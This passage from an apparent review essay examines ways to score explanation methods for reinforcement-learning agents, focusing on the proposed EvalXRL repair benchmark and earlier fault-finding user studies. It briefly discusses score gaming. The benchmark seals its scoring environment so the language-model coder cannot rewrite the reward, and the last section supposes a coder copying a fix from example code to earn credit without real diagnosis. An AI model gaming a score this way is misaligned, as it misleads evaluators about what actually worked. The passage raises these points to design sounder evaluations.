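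Guo and colleagues show how to avoid choosing a decision problem when the fact in question has only two possible values. Any such problem breaks down into simple ones in which the decision-maker switches action at some threshold probability. In the constructed example, she retrains the robot if the chance of a fault is above 20% and the game character if it is above 80%. An evaluator can calculate the value of information at every threshold and report the lowest value.

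As written, however, the formula takes the lowest value over thresholds from 0 to 1, and that value is always zero. At a threshold of 0, the decision-maker takes the same action whatever she learns, so no signal has any value. The evaluator has to narrow the range to get a useful number, which again requires a judgement about costs.

### Estimating the benchmark for maps and clips

The ideal reasoner must know how often each signal occurs with each version of the fact. If every signal in the data is unique, as almost every clip is, it can look up the right answer for each one. If the goal study's 80 artefacts per method all looked different, the calculation would give every method a perfect score and a value of 0.75, and it would give 80 pictures of random noise the same result.

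Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar signals into groups and estimating the probabilities for each group. They split the data in two, try many numbers of groups, and keep the best-scoring grouping whose score on the first half exceeds its score on the second by less than a small margin (0.01 in most of their examples). They also advise evaluators to show participants in the user study the grouped signals, because people who see the original signals may be able to score above the benchmark.

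Someone would have to define which saliency maps or clips are similar. Two Ms. Pac-Man clips might be grouped because the maze looks the same or because the agent flees from a ghost in both, and only the second grouping reveals much about the agent's goal. The house-price researchers instead train a program to predict the fact from the signal. They suggest that this could also handle images such as saliency maps, but the result then depends on the program, as it does with trained simulated readers. The goal study's 80 artefacts per method are too few for either approach, so an evaluator would have to generate many more from the published agents.

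### Purposes that aren't decisions

People also want explanations for reasons other than making a decision. A researcher may just want to know how an agent works. The statistician Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of information to propose a measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge. It measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty, so it needs no utility function. In the example of the faulty agents, the clips and the map each provide about 0.31 bits, where one bit would settle whether an agent is faulty. They are therefore equally informative by this measure, which is reasonable for someone who is only curious but doesn't help anyone choose between them for the robot.

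Guo and colleagues' framework can accommodate some of this, since it lets the action be a stated belief, which the evaluator scores for accuracy. But the evaluator still needs a hidden fact to check the belief against. Regulators who want someone to answer for an agent's behaviour, or users who feel they are owed a reason, may not be asking about such a fact. Even some of a developer's questions, such as what an agent's current sub-goal is, fall outside the framework because they have no known answer.

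## Can explanations be scored by how well they help repair a broken agent?

A developer who tries to fix a misbehaving agent doesn't need an answer key to check whether it now performs better. Rachum and colleagues want to score explanation methods this way. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, would give a broken agent and one explanation method to a language model that can run commands, edit files and train agents, then measure the repaired agent's performance. They published the design in August 2026 without results and left the pilot run to a follow-up paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early October.

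### One repair attempt

To keep the language model apart from the agent under repair, Rachum and colleagues call it the coder. Suppose the fault is a discount of 0.3 instead of 0.99, as in the corridor. One attempt would go like this:

1. The evaluator plants the fault by changing the training code or the environment, and trains an agent with it.
2. The coder gets the source code, the agent's parameters and one explanation method. The method comes as a "dossier" with papers, instructions, code and analysis tools.
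3. The coder runs the method, forms a hypothesis about the fault, and runs the method again with other settings to test it. It can repeat this as often as its budget for the session allows.
4. The coder edits the code or the settings, retrains the agent and submits it.
5. A second, sealed computer environment plays the submitted agent and records its performance.

The coder can't open the sealed environment, so it can't raise the score by rewriting the reward there. It also has no internet access, so it can't look up solutions. It doesn't have to name the cause of the fault. Rachum and colleagues considered scoring the diagnosis too, but they expect judgements about whether the coder found the root cause to be subjective, so they will only note them alongside the score.

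Unlike Step 3, most of the user studies gave people a fixed explanation and asked them questions about it. In EvalXRL, a method that supports follow-up questions can get credit for them.

### Environments, faults and methods

Rachum and colleagues plan to use three environments and are considering the pole-balancing task as a fourth. Treasure Grid is a 6 by 6 grid with large treasures worth 10, small ones worth 1 and pits worth -5. In Datacenter Cooling, the agent controls cooling units for racks of servers, and its reward combines energy cost, safe temperatures and equipment wear. In Traffic Light Control, the agent sets the signals at several junctions to reduce delays and queues.

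| Environment | Planted fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure Grid | Reward clipping | Large and small treasures look equally valuable |
| Treasure Grid | Discount of 0.3 | The agent settles for small treasures nearby |
| Treasure Grid | Large treasure worth 1.5 | The long walk to it no longer pays |
| Treasure Grid | Penalty for each step | The agent hovers near small treasures |
| Datacenter Cooling | Trained on summer weather, used in winter | The agent meets conditions it never learned |
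| Datacenter Cooling | Sensor reads 5°C too high | The agent responds to the wrong temperature |
| Datacenter Cooling | Exploitable energy term | The agent varies its settings to look efficient and breaks temperature limits |
| Traffic Light Control | Trained off-peak, used at rush hour | The agent meets heavier traffic than it learned to handle |
| Traffic Light Control | Exploitable throughput term | The agent switches signals back and forth while queues grow |

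The two cases of changed conditions involve no error in the code, so the coder can't find them by proofreading.

The candidate methods are the four from the corridor (saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS clips, reward decomposition and decision trees) and three others: AXIS, counterfactual analysis, which compares the agent's actions or rewards with alternatives, and programmatic policies, which rewrite the agent's policy as a short program.

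They also plan two controls. In the no-method baseline, the coder has to debug using only the source code, the parameters and the environment. In the "cheat oracle", it gets a plain description of the fault, which should show roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help.

A first round would test four methods and two controls on nine faults. With the planned minimum of six attempts for each pairing of a method or control with a fault, that makes 324 attempts, each of which would probably involve retraining an agent at least once. This would be a lot of work for human developers, which is one reason to use a language model.

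### The repair score

The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair recovers:

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{broken}}$ is the performance of the faulty agent, $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the performance of an agent without the fault, and $P_{\text{post}}$ is the performance of the repaired agent. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In this constructed example, the broken agent collects 2 points and the clean agent collects 10.

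| Attempt | Final performance | Unclipped score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a method | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With a helpful method | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With a misleading method | 1 | −0.125 | 0 |

The main result for each method is its lift, which is its score minus the no-method score on the same fault. The helpful method has a lift of 0.25.

Rachum and colleagues report both clipped and unclipped scores because clipping hides harm. Suppose that, on a harder fault, a coder without a method doesn't improve the agent and scores 0, while a coder with a misleading method makes the agent worse, leaving it at 1. The clipped lift is 0, as if the method had made no difference, but the unclipped lift is −0.125.

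Without clipping, one disastrous attempt can dominate the average score. If five attempts repair the agent perfectly and a sixth leaves it at −70 points, the unclipped average is −0.67 and the clipped average is 0.83. Clipped and unclipped scores are both unreliable when the fault does little damage. If the broken agent already collects 9 of the 10 points, ordinary variation of one point between training runs can move the score by 1.

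### What the benchmark could find

Rachum and colleagues state three hypotheses, and they deliberately don't predict which methods will help with which faults.

The first is that different methods will help with different faults. The constructed scores below show why this matters.

| Method | Large treasure worth too little | Faulty sensor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
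| Saliency map | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The two methods tie on average score, and a developer who picked one at random would expect a score of 0.60. If she correctly suspected a reward fault and picked reward decomposition, she would get 0.90. The averages also depend on which faults the evaluator happened to include. A second reward fault with the same scores as the first would put reward decomposition ahead by 0.70 to 0.50, and a second sensor fault would instead put it behind by the same margin.

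To test the hypothesis, Rachum and colleagues will measure how far each cell departs from what its row and column averages predict. The top left cell departs by $0.90-0.60-0.60+0.60=0.30$, and the squared departures of the four cells add up to 0.36. The team will then shuffle the method labels within each fault many times and check whether the real total is larger than the totals from the shuffled data.

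The test would need to shuffle the labels attempt by attempt. If each cell held six attempts with identical scores, the shuffled totals would average about 0.016, so 0.36 would clearly stand out. If the test shuffled whole cells instead, half of the possible shuffles would give 0.36 again, and the result would not be significant.

Rachum and colleagues argue that if the first hypothesis is right, nobody can rank the methods on a single scale. That doesn't quite follow, because one method can be better on every fault by different amounts. If one method scored 0.80 and 0.40 on two faults and another scored 0.40 and 0.20, the first would lead by 0.40 on one fault and 0.20 on the other, and with enough attempts the test would show an interaction. The evaluator therefore also has to check whether the order of the methods changes from fault to fault.

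The hypothesis could fail in two ways. If all the scores were about the same, Rachum and colleagues would conclude that no method is useful, but that follows only if the scores are also no higher than the baseline. If some methods were better than others on every fault, a single ranking would be enough.

The second hypothesis is that the cheat oracle will score high but not always perfectly, because a coder may know what is wrong and still fail to fix it. If the coder scored 0.50 with no method and 0.90 with the oracle, better diagnosis would raise the score by about 0.40, and the remaining gap of 0.10 would be due to the difficulty of engineering the fix. A method could beat the oracle if its output pointed more directly to the fix than the oracle's description did.

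The third hypothesis is that at least one method will do significantly worse than no method on at least one fault. Rachum and colleagues expect this when a method shows a symptom that is real but isn't the cause, as when the corridor's saliency map leads the developer to inspect the image processing. If they find no such case, they will take that as a sign that explanations are at worst useless.

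Rachum and colleagues could draw that conclusion only with enough attempts. Four methods and nine faults give 36 comparisons, and if only one comparison showed harm, their correction for false alarms would require a p-value below about 0.0014. With six pairs of attempts, one of the tests they suggest, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a p-value below 1/64, or about 0.016. Detecting a single harmful case with this test would take at least ten pairs. They will set the final number after a pilot, so they can still correct this.

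### Finding faults that researchers planted

Until someone runs EvalXRL, the closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers planted a fault and asked people to find it.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river on floating logs. One agent played well. A second saw cars from too far away and became so cautious that it often ran out of moves. A third was trained with a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for getting across, and never tried to cross it.

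They compared eleven ways of choosing clips, and analysed answers from 77 people who each saw six of the eleven. Among other things, participants said which parts of the game each agent needed to practise more. The table shows how far their answers were from the record of where the agents died, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Clips shown | Good agent | Overcautious agent | Agent that avoids water |
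|---|---|---|---|
| High and low points in expected reward | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The first two rows are a real example of the crossing pattern in the constructed table, since each choice of clips worked for one agent and misled people about another. The third row shows that a good general choice can still exist despite such a pattern, because clips of common and rare situations did about as well as any others for all three agents on this question. Those clips did less well when people judged where the agents spent their time, and Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no technique worked for every agent in every respect.

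The answer key may partly explain the poor results for the third agent. The key counts deaths in each part of the game, and this agent never entered the river, so it never died there. Cars killed it 3,604 times in 2,000 test games. A participant who correctly saw that it needed to practise crossing the river would have moved further from the "right" answer. A repair score avoids this mistake because an agent that learns to cross the river will score higher, regardless of what anyone thinks was wrong with it.

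Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, planted a fault that people couldn't see by watching the agent play. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from its input. The two agents had similar average scores. Sixty people who weren't machine learning experts watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied explanations of ten screens from each agent and answered again.

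Half of the participants saw counterfactual states, which are screens that a neural network has redrawn slightly so that the agent would choose a different action. The other half saw the most similar real screen on which the agent had chosen a different action.

| Explanation | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked it after | Named the exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn screen | 57% | 90% | 60% |
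| Most similar real screen | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the exact fault before seeing the explanations. The real screens were barely better than guessing, which would get both the agent and the fault right 12.5% of the time. The fall from 63% to 47% wasn't statistically significant, but people in that group often said the images confused them. The nearest real screen could differ from the original in many ways, which hid the one difference that mattered. The faulty agent's ship never moved in its redrawn screens, which showed the fault almost directly.

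The 90% result is impressive, but the test gave the explanations several advantages. Olson and colleagues first tried hiding other objects, and rejected some of the resulting agents because people could spot the problem just by watching. They also told participants that one agent had a faulty sensor and gave them a list of four objects it might not see, which developers usually don't have when an agent misbehaves.

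### When nobody names the suspects

Research on image classifiers suggests that such a list makes a big difference. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several bugs in classifiers. For one bug, they showed every bird in the training data against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo, so the classifier learned the backgrounds. For another, they made 10% of the training labels wrong. Maps of important pixels clearly showed that the first classifier relied on backgrounds. For images with wrong labels, the maps looked much the same whether the classifier had learned from the wrong label or the right one. This fits the first hypothesis of Rachum and colleagues, who based their approach on these tests.

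In the same work, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. They firmly rejected classifiers with wrong labels, mostly because they saw wrong predictions, and hardly used the maps. They were less sure about classifiers that relied on backgrounds, even though most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the predictions because they already knew the dog breeds.

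Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a fault they aren't looking for. They told only some of their 200 participants which misleading signals a classifier might have learned, such as a tag in the corner of the picture. Participants who weren't told did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers with any of the three kinds of explanation. Their median rating for those classifiers was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation.

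Even with the hint, only TCAV led people to reject them, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names. The saliency maps also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier didn't use it, which would lead a developer to look for a fault that isn't there.

These results suggest that explanations are more useful for checking a hypothesis than for coming up with one. If the same holds for agents, EvalXRL may mostly give high scores to methods that a coder can use to test its own ideas.

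### Asking questions and fixing agents

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai and Amir, 2025) presents a system for testing ideas. The user describes a kind of behaviour over time, and the system plays clips that match. In the corridor, a developer could ask for runs that start next to the small treasure and end there. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reports that people with no background in the underlying logic did better at a debugging task with the system than with a fixed explanation, and were more open to new hypotheses.

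Rachum and colleagues point out that people who watched a fixed set of HIGHLIGHTS clips had more correct first guesses than people who used ASQ-IT. The ASQ-IT users moved ahead only after they had checked their ideas. Fixed clips may be the better starting point because users can't ask a useful question until they suspect something. Rachum and colleagues consider varying the number of queries, down to a single one, to measure how much each method gains from repeated use.

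In these studies, people found faults but didn't fix them. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) does both with a method called LEGIBLE, which learns rules from an agent's most important decisions and extends them to situations that should be equivalent. For instance, an agent that turns right to escape a threat on its left should turn left when the picture is mirrored. LEGIBLE then makes the agent follow the extended rules. If the agent does better with a rule than without it, it had learned to act well in one situation but not in an equivalent one.

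LEGIBLE found weaknesses in every agent tested, across six Pac-Man environments and five driving environments. In the best case, the rules raised the average total reward by 273%, without retraining, according to Rachum and colleagues. The study did not compare LEGIBLE with other explanation methods, so it is unclear whether a developer with a saliency map or a few clips would have found the same weaknesses.

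Tools that look useful may also fail to help a language model, as the AuditBench and Pando experiments with auditing tools showed. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment in ordinary programming in which full records of a program's execution improved a language model's repairs in only two of six set-ups. These results are a good reason to include the no-method baseline and to expect that some methods will not beat it.

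### A coding agent reads differently from a person

An explanation that helps a language model may not help a human developer. Rachum and colleagues reply that engineers increasingly leave debugging to coding agents, so the result matters even if it applies only to those agents. For human developers, they propose using the benchmark to rule out methods, because they think a method that doesn't help the language model is unlikely to help a person.

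This filter could reject good methods. Mills and colleagues found explanations that helped people predict a model's answers about hiring but didn't help GPT-4, which predicted well without them. A method's format could also count against it. A coder that works from a command line may have to read HIGHLIGHTS clips as still images or lists of positions, which lose the motion that makes the clips easy for people to follow.

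Rachum and colleagues plan to compare the coder's verdicts with those of about twelve human programmers. They would score the people on tasks such as predicting the agent's next action or naming its goal, because success at repair would also depend on programming skill. This is sensible, but the comparison would then show only whether explanations help people understand agents, not whether they help people repair them.

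### What the coder can find without help

The coder in EvalXRL can read all the source code, so it may find a discount factor of 0.3 in the training file without any explanation. If it scores 0.95 without an explanation method, adding one can raise its score by at most 0.05. The coder could also write its own saliency tool or record its own clips, and then the no-method baseline would include explanations. Rachum and colleagues plan to give it little more than a command line, partly because the explanation methods might add less if the coder builds its own tools.

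They defend full access by arguing that a method that doesn't help a coder with the source code is unlikely to help one without it. It seems just as plausible that such a method would help people without the code, because someone who can only watch the agent could learn from a reward chart what the coder can already read in the settings. The benchmark would not measure that benefit.

### The method and its packaging

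The coder receives a dossier that includes instructions and examples, so a method's score depends on these as well as on the method. A clumsy dossier could make a good method look useless, and researchers could raise a method's score by writing better instructions without changing the method.

Rachum and colleagues will publish every dossier and invite the inventors of each method to submit their own. They also suggest testing each method with a short and a detailed dossier. If a method scored 0.60 with one and 0.75 with the other, a rival's score of 0.70 would be weak evidence about which method was better. Developers also need instructions, so a combined score for the method and its dossier may be more useful in practice, but it should be labelled as a score for both.

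### Planted faults and memorised ones

The nine faults come from a hand-made list. Real systems also suffer from corrupted data, mismatched software versions and errors in handling random numbers. Rachum and colleagues admit that a high score would be evidence only about the faults on their list. They drew on published catalogues of real faults and cite research in which small coding details affected performance more than the choice of training algorithm. They might also collect bugs from the public records of reinforcement learning software, although such bugs often depend on details of one project.

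*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) raises the same issue for classifiers. A planted bug has to be strong enough for the model to learn reliably, but it should also look natural. The paper adds that the usefulness of local explanations depends on which examples people inspect. This would also be true in EvalXRL, where a saliency map for cell A of the corridor can help and one for cell D can't. The coder has to choose where to look, so a method that guides the choice should do better.

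The coder may also recognize these faults from its training data, which probably includes descriptions of reward clipping and similar errors, as well as the code of the explanation methods. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 recited from memory the parts of a well-known network circuit that tools for explaining models are supposed to discover. They propose checking whether the coder can identify a fault from a description alone, before it sees the environment. They also propose holding back some new combinations of faults and testing coders from several companies.

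The no-method baseline helps account for memorised faults, which a coder can fix with or without an explanation, but it doesn't account for the coder's familiarity with particular methods. A coder that has seen thousands of pages about saliency maps will probably use them better than a method from 2026 that it has seen only in the dossier. Testing on new combinations of faults wouldn't remove this advantage for older methods.

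### Repair without understanding

A coder might repair the agent just by resetting every training setting. The no-method baseline partly corrects for this, because a coder without a method can do the same. But if a dossier contained example code with a discount of 0.99, the coder could copy that number, repair the agent and give the method a high lift without running the method.

Rachum and colleagues concede this risk. A developer who only needs a working agent may not mind how the coder fixed it, unless the same fault returns in a different form. She can't tell from the score of a single repair whether the coder could fix it again.
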